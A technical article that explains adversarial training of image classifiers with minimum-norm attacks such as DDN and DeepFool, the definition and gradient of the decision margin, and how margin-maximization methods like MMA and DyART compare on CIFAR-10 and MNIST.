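# Adversarial training with minimum-norm attacks and margin maximization

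## Margins, perturbation budgets and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm alters the training images and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. The standard method sets the same limit on how much the attack can change each image.

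Since about 2018, several research groups have tried dropping that uniform limit. For each image, their methods look for roughly the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it. Some methods then train on the changed image, while others use the size of the change to set how strongly to attack that image during training. The groups hope to produce a network that resists attacks of many sizes and loses less accuracy on ordinary images. Most experiments use MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and a few use ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

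### Scores, perturbations and budgets

A classifier gives an input x a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The logit of class j is written f_j(x), and the true class is y. The logit margin is f_y(x) minus the highest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, meaning the true class ties with another class for the highest logit.

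A perturbation δ is the array of changes that an attacker adds to the pixel values of an image x, giving x + δ. Researchers measure its size with a norm. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value, however many other values change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that δ may have.

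The most common budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps (some papers just write ε = 8). The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which restricts the attacker differently. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 makes a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, far over 0.5. But an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would let the attacker change a single value by half its range.

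These perturbation budgets are conventions. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found no stated reason for them. They also found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three then-recent machine-learning conferences reported results at a single budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) still uses 8/255 and 0.5 as the reference points for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 and 3.0 for ImageNet.

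### Two attack problems

An attacker can pose the task in two ways. The fixed-budget problem is to do as much damage as possible within ε:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the true class a lower probability. The minimum-norm problem is to find the smallest perturbation that works at all:

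minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the classifier getting x + δ wrong

In both problems the perturbed pixels must also stay within the valid range.

The standard tool for the fixed-budget problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of adversarial training. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step

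x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

The sign of the gradient ∇L gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value, and each step moves the value by a fixed amount α in that direction. The projection Π then clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε. In ℓ2, the step instead follows the gradient, rescaled to length α, and the projection shortens δ to length ε whenever it is longer than that.

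*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains why minimum-norm attacks are harder to build than norm-bounded ones. The norm-bounded constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε concerns only δ, so an algorithm that oversteps can shrink δ. A minimum-norm attack must instead make the classifier wrong, which depends on the whole network, and no simple projection enforces that. The Carlini–Wagner attack, the leading ℓ2 method at the time, handles this constraint by minimising the squared length of δ plus C times a term that penalises a correct prediction. If C is too small, the image stays correctly classified, and if it is too large, the perturbation is longer than necessary. The best value of C ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images. Searching for it often takes thousands of iterations, which is impractical inside a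 training loop. Rony and colleagues developed the DDN attack to try to make the search fast enough for training.

Solving the minimum-norm problem takes more effort than solving the fixed-budget one, but it gives more information. A misclassified input exists within budget ε exactly when the smallest successful perturbation is no longer than ε, so the minimum-norm solution answers the fixed-budget question for every ε. For testing, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends running a minimum-norm attack once, sorting the images by distance, and reading off the accuracy at any budget. PGD needs a separate run for each budget, or a binary search for each image.

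### The margin

The length of that smallest successful perturbation is the margin. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define it as

d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that the logit margin at x + δ is zero or less

The margin is zero if the classifier already gets x wrong. Otherwise it is the distance from x to the decision boundary, and the point x + δ that attains it is the closest adversarial example. (A tie counts as an error under this definition.)

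For a linear classifier the margin has an exact formula. In a two-class example, the true class outscores the other by w·x + b, with w = (3, 4) and b = 0. At x = (1, 0.5) the logit margin is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5, which a successful perturbation must reduce to zero. In ℓ2 the most efficient perturbation points directly opposite to w and lowers the logit margin by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of length. The ℓ2 margin is therefore 5/5 = 1, and the closest boundary point is (0.4, −0.3). In ℓ∞ the attacker can lower both coordinates by t, which reduces the logit margin by 3t + 4t = 7t. The ℓ∞ margin is therefore 5/7, or about 0.71, and the closest boundary point is (2/7, −3/14). This example ignores the limits on pixel values. By the same reasoning, for any linear classifier and any correctly classified point, the ℓ2 margin is the logit margin divided by ‖w‖₂, and the ℓ∞ margin is the logit margin divided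 by the sum of the absolute weights.

Multiplying w by ten raises the logit margin from 5 to 50 but leaves both distances unchanged, so a large logit margin is by itself weak evidence of robustness.

Deep networks have no such formula. An attack finds a perturbation that changes the prediction, but a shorter one may exist, so the length of that perturbation is only an upper bound on the true margin. A weak attack overestimates the margin and makes the network look more robust than it is.

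### Training with one budget for every image

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from the attacked images.

One training step on CIFAR-10, with their settings, starts by drawing a batch of images. For each image, the attack picks a random starting point within 8/255 and takes seven PGD steps of size 2/255. The training step then holds the perturbed images fixed, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights. The next batch gets a new attack computed against the updated network. In the linear example above, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 moves the point from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0) and cuts the logit margin from 5 to 1.5. With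 a logistic loss, the update then adds a small multiple of (0.5, 0) to w, whereas ordinary training would have added a multiple of (1, 0.5).

Although the worst perturbation depends on the weights, Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies holding the perturbation fixed when the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for the usual networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They rely instead on observing that the loss on attacked images falls steadily during training. Their large CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training.

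The objection to a single budget starts from this loss of accuracy. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that on CIFAR-10 a budget of 8/255 is too large for some images and too small for others. One training image of a bird, for example, has images of deer within 8/255 of it, so a network that fully met the training objective would have to label those deer as birds. Other images are so far from any other class that the network could withstand much larger perturbations of them without losing accuracy, but training at 8/255 doesn't require this. Ding and colleagues also object that ε is in practice a guess about what people will fail to notice. The accuracy of their own fixed-budget networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.14% with a training budget of 8/255 to 68.86% with 16/255 and 10.90% with 24/255, which is about what random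 guessing achieves with ten classes. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also objects that a fixed ε treats all data equally.

The complaint seems partly right, but it treats two distances as one. The first is the distance from an image to something a person would label differently, which the bird and deer examples illustrate. The second is the margin, the distance from the image to the network's current decision boundary. Training algorithms can estimate only the margin, and it changes with every update. An image may have a small margin because it is ambiguous or because the network has not learned it yet, and the right perturbation budget is presumably different in the two cases.

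Some of the lost accuracy may instead reflect limited network capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse into predicting one class for every input, and that larger networks fitted the attacked images better. Balaji and colleagues present their own explanation as a hypothesis.

### What the mean margin measures

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share whose margin exceeds ε. In practice, researchers report the share that the network still classifies correctly under every attack they tried within ε. They often use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

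Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls to zero. The area under it equals the mean margin. To see why, take one image with margin d. It counts as robust for every budget from 0 up to d and for none after that, so it contributes a strip of length d. Averaging the strips over all images gives the mean margin on one side and the area under the curve on the other:

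mean of d = ∫ (robust accuracy at ε) dε, from 0 to ∞

An image that the network already misclassifies has margin zero and adds nothing. The same identity holds for guaranteed distances, as *MACER* (2020) notes for provably robust networks.

The mean margin has long been used to measure robustness. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined robustness as the average smallest perturbation that flips the predicted label, and contrasted it with the margin of a support vector machine, which is the smallest distance over all training points. (The 2015 definition gives misclassified points a positive distance, so its average differs slightly from the mean margin.) The mean margin is also the stated target of MMA, the max-margin method of Ding and colleagues. It seems attractive because raising it raises robust accuracy averaged over all perturbation budgets,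 with no need to choose one.

However, the mean margin does not show which images account for a gain. Suppose classifier A has margins 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 on four test images, and classifier B has margins 0, 0, 0.1 and 2.3. B looks better because its mean margin is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for A.

| Budget ε | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 75% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 75% | 25% |
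| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 25% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 25% |

A is more robust than B at every perturbation budget below 0.6. B has the larger mean margin because one image lies very far from the boundary, but it is more robust than A only at budgets of 1.2 and above. That advantage doesn't matter if perturbations that large would change what a person sees in the picture.

Curves for real networks cross too. On CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues compared four robustly trained networks and found that the adversarially trained one had the lowest error at 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). Those networks were small, but Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack rankings of newer ones over a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Rankings probably change less among networks built for the same threat, because twelve of the 20 were trained only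 against ℓ∞ attacks. In ℓ∞, they saw only one pair of defences swap order beyond the reference budget.

In randomized smoothing, training for a larger average distance appears to have made results on hard images worse. The method classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote, and guarantees a radius within which the vote cannot change. Researchers often rank such classifiers by their average guaranteed radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found that the training methods with the best averages on CIFAR-10 did worse on hard images than plain training with Gaussian noise, and owed their higher averages to easy images. Part of the reason is that the radius rises very steeply as the vote nears unanimity. With noise of standard deviation 1, raising the winning share of votes from 99% to 99.9% increases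 the radius from about 2.3 to about 3, roughly as much as raising the share from nothing to 76%. Ordinary margins don't depend on this formula, so for margin maximization the finding is only a reason to check the small margins separately.

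## How a weight update increases a margin

To increase the margin of an image x by gradient descent, a training algorithm needs the derivative of the margin with respect to the weights θ. A linear classifier has an exact formula for the margin, which is easy to differentiate. For a deep network, an attack has to search for the smallest successful perturbation δ*, whose length ‖δ*‖ is the margin. The weights don't appear in the formula for this length. They only determine which perturbations δ succeed by bringing the logit margin φ(x + δ, θ) to zero or below. If the training code holds δ* fixed and differentiates its length with respect to the weights, the result is zero, because a fixed perturbation has the same length whatever the weights are.

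Fixed-budget adversarial training avoids this problem because the attacker chooses from the same set of perturbations whatever the weights are, as Danskin's theorem requires. Ding and colleagues note that the theorem cannot be applied directly to the margin, because the set of successful perturbations changes with every update.

### The gradient of the margin

Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking the closest adversarial example as the weights change. Their argument for ℓ2 is given below in terms of φ, where they use the loss −φ.

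A small change Δθ in the weights shifts the decision boundary, and δ* shifts by some Δδ* to stay on it. The logit margin at x + δ* is therefore zero both before and after, and the two effects on it must cancel:

∇θφ · Δθ + ∇xφ · Δδ* = 0

Both gradients are those at x + δ*. At the closest boundary point, δ* also meets the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise sliding along the boundary would shorten it. The gradient ∇xφ then points straight back towards x, and each unit of distance away from x lowers φ by ‖∇xφ‖₂. If the margin grows by Δd, the second term is therefore −‖∇xφ‖₂ Δd. Solving for Δd gives the gradient:

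∇θ d = ∇θφ(x + δ*, θ) / ‖∇xφ(x + δ*, θ)‖₂

A small enough weight update that raises the logit margin φ at the closest adversarial example also increases the input's distance to the decision boundary. The increase is larger where φ is flatter in input space, because the boundary, where φ = 0, then moves further for the same rise in φ.

This is Proposition 2.1 of Ding and colleagues. Their formula for the scaling factor is missing a minus sign, so as printed it implies that raising the loss increases the margin. The first-order condition in their proof implies the correct sign, and their algorithm lowers the loss.

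In practice, the training code finds δ*, holds it fixed, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss at x + δ*. The step is the same as in fixed-budget adversarial training, except that the perturbation ends on the boundary instead of using up a budget. The formula does not help with an image that the network misclassifies, because the image's margin is zero and normally stays zero under a small weight change. Margin methods therefore need some ordinary classification loss for these images.

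### When the formula holds

Proposition 2.1 assumes that δ* is unique and that the norm and the loss are twice continuously differentiable near it. It also requires a certain matrix of derivatives to have full rank, which rules out, for example, a boundary that curves around x as tightly as a sphere centred on x. Under these conditions, the implicit function theorem guarantees that δ* varies smoothly with the weights.

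Common networks violate the smoothness assumption. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, are piecewise linear, and the ℓ∞ norm is not differentiable everywhere. Proposition 2.2 covers ReLU networks but makes the weaker claim that some direction in weight space lowers the loss at δ*, and that moving the weights in that direction increases the margin. The proof uses the ball of radius d around x, where d is the current margin. Before the update, the largest value of −φ in this ball is zero, and only δ* attains it. A small enough step that lowers −φ at δ* makes the maximum negative, so the network classifies every point in the ball correctly and the margin exceeds d. Part of the proof is a sketch, and it assumes that the loss at δ* is not already at a local minimum. Unlike Proposition 2.1, Proposition 2.2 does not quantify the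 increase in the margin.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived an exact gradient for every ℓp norm from p = 1 to ∞. Their Theorem 4 covers any smooth function h of the margin:

∇θ h(d) = h′(d) · ∇θφ(x + δ*, θ) / ‖∇xφ(x + δ*, θ)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

With h(d) = d and p = 2, this is the formula above. (Their training method, DyART, chooses an h that gives small margins more weight.) For ℓ∞, q is 1, so the denominator is the sum of the absolute slopes. At a closest boundary point in ℓ∞, φ can depend to first order only on pixel values that the attacker has changed by the full d. If φ also depended on another pixel value, the attacker could change that one further without increasing the ℓ∞ distance, and then reduce the other changes. So when the margin grows by Δd, all the pixel values that matter move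 by Δd together, and φ falls by the sum of their absolute slopes times Δd.

Theorem 4 requires φ to be differentiable at the boundary point and the point to move smoothly as the weights change. A ReLU network can violate the first condition because its boundary consists of flat pieces, and where a corner of the misclassified region points towards an image, the closest adversarial example is at that corner.

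For a single image, the denominator only sets the length of the step. In a batch, it also sets how much each image counts, so leaving it out gives extra weight to images whose boundary point lies where φ is steep. Xu and colleagues object that MMA, the training method of Ding and colleagues, treats the denominator as a constant and so does not properly follow the margin gradient.

### A check on the linear classifier

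In the earlier example, w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 0.5), the ℓ2 margin is 1, and the closest boundary point is (0.4, −0.3). The logit margin at any point z is w·z, so its gradient with respect to w is z itself, and its gradient with respect to the input is w, with length 5. If b stays at zero, the formula gives

∇w d = (0.4, −0.3) / 5 = (0.08, −0.06)

Differentiating the exact margin w·x/‖w‖₂ directly gives (0.2, 0.1) − (0.12, 0.16), which is the same vector. A step of size one changes w to (3.08, 3.94). The logit margin becomes 5.05 and the length of w becomes about 5.001, so the margin rises from 1 to about 1.01.

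The gradient is perpendicular to w, so the update turns the boundary instead of scaling the weights up. Scaling would not increase the margin, because it leaves every distance to the boundary unchanged.

In ℓ∞, the closest boundary point is (2/7, −3/14) and the denominator is 3 + 4 = 7, so the gradient is about (0.041, −0.031). Differentiating w·x/(w₁ + w₂) gives the same result.

### Linear estimates of the margin

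Earlier methods mostly treated a deep network as if it were linear near the image. The estimated distance from x to the boundary with class j is then

(f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇x f_y(x) − ∇x f_j(x)‖_q

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a training loss based on this estimate. For a target margin γ, the loss for class j is γ minus the estimated distance, or zero if that distance exceeds γ. A misclassified image has a negative estimated distance for at least one class, so its loss for that class is more than γ. The method either sums the losses over the wrong classes or takes the largest, and it can apply the same penalty to distances measured in hidden layers.

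Differentiating the loss exactly would require second derivatives. Elsayed and colleagues avoid these by treating the denominator as a constant during each weight update and recomputing it for the next. On MNIST this made little difference to accuracy, and training took roughly 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy. In the linear example, the shortcut gives the update (0.2, 0.1), which is the true gradient (0.08, −0.06) plus (0.12, 0.16). The added term is a multiple of w and leaves the margin unchanged, which suggests why the shortcut can be harmless. In a deep network, though, the update raises the logit margin at the image but is not guaranteed to raise it at the boundary.

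The distance estimate fails when the slope at the image differs from the slope further out. For example, the one-dimensional classifier φ(z) = tanh(10z) is nearly flat except close to zero. At z = 0.5 the true margin is 0.5, but the linear estimate is about 550. A network that is flat around its training images can appear to have very large margins even though its boundary is close by.

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, found what looks like this failure. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a version of the Elsayed loss simplified to consider only the input layer and the highest-scoring wrong class. They then added parts of DyART: a "burn-in" period of ordinary training, an exponential penalty on small margins, and FAB, a minimum-norm attack that estimates the margin by repeated linear steps. For each method, the table gives the test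 accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞ of the version that did best under APGD-CE, an improved PGD attack that is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Elsayed loss, burn-in and exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Elsayed loss with FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

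A drop from 49% to almost nothing is a strong sign of gradient masking, where the loss surface makes gradient attacks fail even though the network isn't robust. Measuring the distance with FAB did not help. Brooks and colleagues attribute DyART's result mainly to the margin gradient, which the other versions lack. That seems plausible, but they didn't test the gradient alone, and DyART differs from each of the other versions in more than one component. The correct gradient was also not enough, since the DyART model they selected for clean accuracy reached only 0.01% under AutoAttack.

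DeepFool, an older attack (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), repeats the linear step. It moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the slopes there, and continues until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to get across the boundary. For one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 2.4% for a much slower optimisation attack and 12% for a one-step gradient attack.

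DeepFool can correct a step that stops short of the boundary by taking another, but it can't correct one that goes too far. In the tanh example, its first step would travel about 550 units and change the label, and the attack would stop there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy procedure might not find the smallest perturbation, although they believe its results come close.

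They also fine-tuned networks on images perturbed by DeepFool. This made the networks more robust, while fine-tuning on overly perturbed images made them less so. The margin gradient implies that training on DeepFool's images should increase margins whenever the attack lands near the closest boundary point. However, they measured robustness with DeepFool itself, so part of the improvement could come from DeepFool working less well on the fine-tuned networks. The training method in *Deep Defense* (2018) also relies on DeepFool's perturbation closely approximating the smallest one. Ding and colleagues judged that methods based on first-order estimates had not achieved strong robustness.

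### Guaranteed lower bounds

Other methods increase a lower bound on the true margin. If φ never changes by more than K per unit of distance, the margin is at least φ(x)/K, so training can raise this bound by increasing φ(x) while keeping K small. Ding and colleagues object that limiting the slope everywhere constrains the network so much that it loses accuracy. Penalising the slope only at the training images has the same weakness as the linear estimate.

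A method by Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within a region around each image. Suppose the edge of this region is at distance r from the image, and the decision boundary of the linear function inside it would be at distance s. If s is no larger than r, the margin is exactly s. Otherwise, the margin is only guaranteed to be at least r. The method therefore trains the network to enlarge the region until it contains the nearest boundary point. According to Ding and colleagues, the method applies only to ReLU networks and had so far improved robustness only to small perturbations. The linear region must extend as far as the desired margin, which is harder to achieve for larger perturbations.

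*MACER*, by Zhai and colleagues, maximises the guaranteed radius of a classifier that uses randomized smoothing. This radius is an explicit function of the share of votes for the winning class, so training can differentiate it without an attack. But the radius is only a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's margin, and it holds only with high probability. It gives no guarantee for the underlying network when it classifies an image without the noise and the vote.

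### Average margin and minimum margin

Margin maximization is much older than adversarial training. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) chooses the linear boundary that classifies every training example correctly and is as far as possible from the closest one. Ding and colleagues maximise the average instead. If the classifier already gets every training example right, and leaving aside any cap on the margins, the two objectives are

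SVM: maximise over θ the smallest margin, min d(xᵢ, yᵢ)

average margin: maximise over θ the sum of the margins, Σ d(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Maximizing the smallest margin and maximizing the average margin can lead to very different boundaries. Suppose a one-dimensional classifier uses a threshold to separate a negative example at 0 from positive examples at 2, 3 and 4. An SVM puts the threshold at 1, where the margins are 1, 1, 2 and 3. As the threshold moves towards 0, the three positive examples' margins grow and the average rises from 1.75 towards 2.25, but the negative example's margin shrinks towards 0.

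The hinge threshold in MMA, d_max, limits this effect because increasing a margin beyond d_max does not improve the objective. With d_max = 1, the best decision threshold is again 1, because it is the only one at which all four margins reach 1. A larger d_max limits the effect less. With d_max = 3, the best decision threshold is again next to the negative example.

Maximizing the minimum margin also has a weakness, because a single mislabelled or ambiguous image can determine the whole objective. Similarly, a hard-margin SVM has no solution when no boundary classifies every example correctly. The margin gradient can also be used to increase the minimum margin, by updating on the image currently closest to the boundary, but Ding and colleagues left that version to future work.

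### When the attack misses the closest point

All of these gradients assume that the attack has found δ*. No practical attack on a deep network can guarantee this, because the search problem is not convex.

An update at the wrong point can reduce the margin. In the linear example, (−0.4, 0.3) also lies on the boundary, at a distance of about 1.41 from x instead of 1. If an attack returns this point, the formula gives the update (−0.08, 0.06), exactly the opposite of the correct one. The new weights are (2.92, 4.06), and the margin falls from 1 to about 0.99. The update does raise the logit margin at (−0.4, 0.3), but it turns the boundary around the origin and brings the part nearest to x closer. (If b could change too, the margin would still rise, but by less than with the correct point.)

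Xu and colleagues argue that a 2019 method by Atzmon and colleagues does not increase the margin directly, because it increases the distance to a boundary point that is not the closest one.

The error is less serious if the point is locally closest, meaning that no boundary point in its neighbourhood is closer to the image. The formula of Xu and colleagues still holds there, but it describes only how that part of the boundary moves, and a closer part may be moving towards the image. Even an attack that always found the closest point would not entirely remove the problem, because the closest point can jump to a distant part of the boundary during training.

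Xu and colleagues checked how often FAB finds a locally closest point. With 100 iterations, its points passed their tests for about 85% of correctly classified images in ℓ∞ and over 90% in ℓ2. With only 20 iterations, most ℓ∞ points failed the test that φ be insensitive to pixel values changed by less than the full amount. Running 100 iterations takes too much compute for routine training, especially since each iteration of standard FAB needs a separate gradient for every class. Passing these tests also doesn't rule out a nearer boundary point elsewhere.

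If the attack misses a closer adversarial point, a hinge threshold can also cause a problem. The measured margin may exceed d_max even though the image's true margin is small, and the algorithm then no longer updates the weights to increase it.

Training can also weaken the attack. When Ding and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on only the closest adversarial examples and misclassified images, the loss became very flat between the original images and the perturbed ones. This made δ* harder to find with PGD, so they added the ordinary loss on unaltered images to make the loss surface steeper again.

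## Training on the closest adversarial examples found by DDN

A training algorithm that follows the margin gradient needs the closest adversarial example to each image in a batch, and new ones after every weight update. Rony and colleagues designed the DDN (decoupled direction and norm) attack to find good approximations in about 100 gradient computations, then trained networks on the results. Working before Ding and colleagues derived the margin gradient, they offered only the intuition that this training pushes the decision boundary away from each image. They acknowledged that it lacks the theoretical guarantees of fixed-budget adversarial training, but since that method also relies on approximations in practice, they argued for choosing between the two by experiment.

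### The cost of the Carlini–Wagner attack

The Carlini–Wagner attack usually searches over nine values of the penalty weight C for each image, running up to 10,000 gradient steps per value. Rony and colleagues timed it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a small convolutional network and one GTX 1080 Ti GPU. It needed about 36,000 gradient computations and took 1,793 seconds. At that rate, one pass through the 50,000 training images (an epoch) would take about 25 hours, and 30 epochs would take a month. DDN with 100 iterations took 4.7 seconds per 1,000 images, or about four minutes per epoch.

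The Carlini–Wagner attack doesn't need to be as slow as it is in the full configuration. In a shorter preliminary paper, Rony and colleagues also ran it with at most 1,000 steps for each C. This cut the time to 171 seconds, which is still 36 times slower than DDN, and increased the mean perturbation by less than 1%.

With only 100 steps in total, the Carlini–Wagner attack is about as fast as DDN but finds longer perturbations. Even after Rony and colleagues tuned its settings for CIFAR-10, its perturbations had a mean length of 0.173 with a single fixed C, compared with 0.150 for DDN. Splitting the 100 steps among four values of C gave a mean of 0.192. A fixed C would probably stop working well as training progresses, because adversarially trained networks often need a higher one.

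### How DDN works

DDN has no penalty term. It keeps a perturbation δ, which starts at zero, and a radius r, which starts at 1 for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point, rescale it to length α, and add it to δ.
2. Multiply r by 1 − γ if the current point was already adversarial, or by 1 + γ if it wasn't.
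3. Rescale δ to length r, which projects the new point onto the sphere of radius r around the original image.
4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range.

After the last iteration, DDN returns the visited adversarial point closest to the original image. Unlike PGD's projection, DDN's can also lengthen a perturbation. (The pseudocode never rescales δ, but in the text and diagram, each step starts from the projected point, as described here.)

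DDN rescales the gradient because its length can change too much during the attack for a single learning rate to suit the whole search. A trained network often gives the true class of an unaltered image a probability very close to 1, so the cross-entropy starts near zero and can grow by several orders of magnitude, and the gradient's length changes with it. DDN sets the length of each step to α, which falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. According to the preliminary paper, α was the only setting that was important to vary during the attack.

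Rony and colleagues chose γ so that the radius can shrink to the size of the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, which alters one colour value by 1/255. Shrinking that far from a radius of 1 in 100 iterations requires a γ of about 0.05, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006.

A linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and an input x = (1, 0.5), whose ℓ2 margin is 1, shows how the radius settles. The classifier gets x right, so the first iteration raises the radius from 1 to 1.05. The gradient step points directly opposite to w and leads to (0.37, −0.34), where the logit margin is −0.25. This point is adversarial, so the second iteration lowers the radius to 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. The logit margin at the resulting point is 0.0125, so the classifier is right again and the third iteration raises the radius to about 1.047.

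One increase and one decrease together multiply the radius by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975, so each new adversarial point is 0.25% closer to x than the last. By iteration 39, DDN has found one at distance 1.0012.

In a deep network, the attack also has to find the right direction. Where the sphere is tangent to the decision boundary, the gradient is parallel to δ, so further steps change only the radius. This is true at the closest adversarial example, but it can also be true at boundary points farther away, so DDN can converge to one of those.

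### How close DDN gets

The table gives the mean ℓ2 length of successful perturbations on 1,000 images per dataset, for networks without adversarial training.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | 1.396 | 0.154 | 0.469 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps, fixed C | 1.592 | 0.173 | 0.986 |
| DeepFool | 1.969 | 0.180 | 0.380 |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.456 | 0.150 | 0.383 |
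| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.424 | 0.148 | 0.362 |

DDN with 100 iterations came within 5% of the full Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets. But on ImageNet, DeepFool's median distance was 0.266, while DDN's was 0.319 even with 1,000 iterations, so DDN must have missed a closer adversarial example for some images.

Rony and colleagues say they used the same DDN settings in every experiment. In their preliminary paper, however, they report using a higher γ for the 100-iteration MNIST run, and the results for that run are identical in both papers. They may therefore have tuned DDN slightly on MNIST.

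For training, the attack's performance on robust networks matters more. On an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's group, DDN with 1,000 iterations found perturbations with a mean length of 1.84, compared with 2.08 for Carlini–Wagner. Taking the shortest perturbation found by DDN, Carlini–Wagner or DeepFool for each image lowered the mean to 1.69, so DDN's perturbations were often much longer than the shortest ones found. On networks trained with DDN, its mean was within 2% of the best of the three attacks. This is reassuring, though training used only 100 iterations. Ding and colleagues also considered 1,000-step DDN fast and effective enough to track the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 images throughout training.

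### The training recipe

At each training step, Rony and colleagues ran 100 iterations of DDN on every image in the batch. They limited the perturbation norm to 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10, and trained only on the cross-entropy of the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps for each CIFAR-10 image, so DDN needs about 14 times as many gradient computations for the attack per update.

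The MNIST network trained for 50 epochs, with a lower learning rate for the last 20. The CIFAR-10 network was a Wide ResNet 28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. It was trained first on unaltered images for 200 epochs, then on DDN examples for only 30 more to save time.

If an image's margin is smaller than the cap, the network trains on a point just across the decision boundary, whereas fixed-budget training would often use a point much farther into the wrong class. In the linear example, with a margin of 1, an ℓ2 budget of 2 moves the image to (−0.2, −1.1), where the logit margin is −5 and the logistic loss is about 5, compared with 0.69 at the closest adversarial example. DDN training therefore pushes the network to shift the boundary slightly, while fixed-budget training pushes it to double the margin.

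If the margin exceeds the cap, the training code shortens the perturbation to the cap. The network then trains on a point partway between the image and the adversarial example that DDN found. It still classifies this point correctly if that example was the closest one. With a cap of 0.5, for instance, the linear example gives (0.7, 0.1), with a logit margin of 2.5. This is much like fixed-budget training, except that the perturbation points towards the nearest part of the boundary, which may differ from the direction that raises the loss most within the budget. (MMA instead stops increasing the margin of an image once it passes the hinge threshold.)

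On the finished network, about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images had measured margins above the cap of 1, and on MNIST the median margin was 2.55, above the cap of 2.4. Margins on training images are usually larger, so by the end, DDN training was close to fixed-budget training for a large share of the data.

Images that the network already misclassifies should enter training almost unchanged, because DDN's starting point for them is already adversarial. The radius then shrinks at every iteration as long as the new points are adversarial too. After 100 such iterations, the radius is about 0.006.

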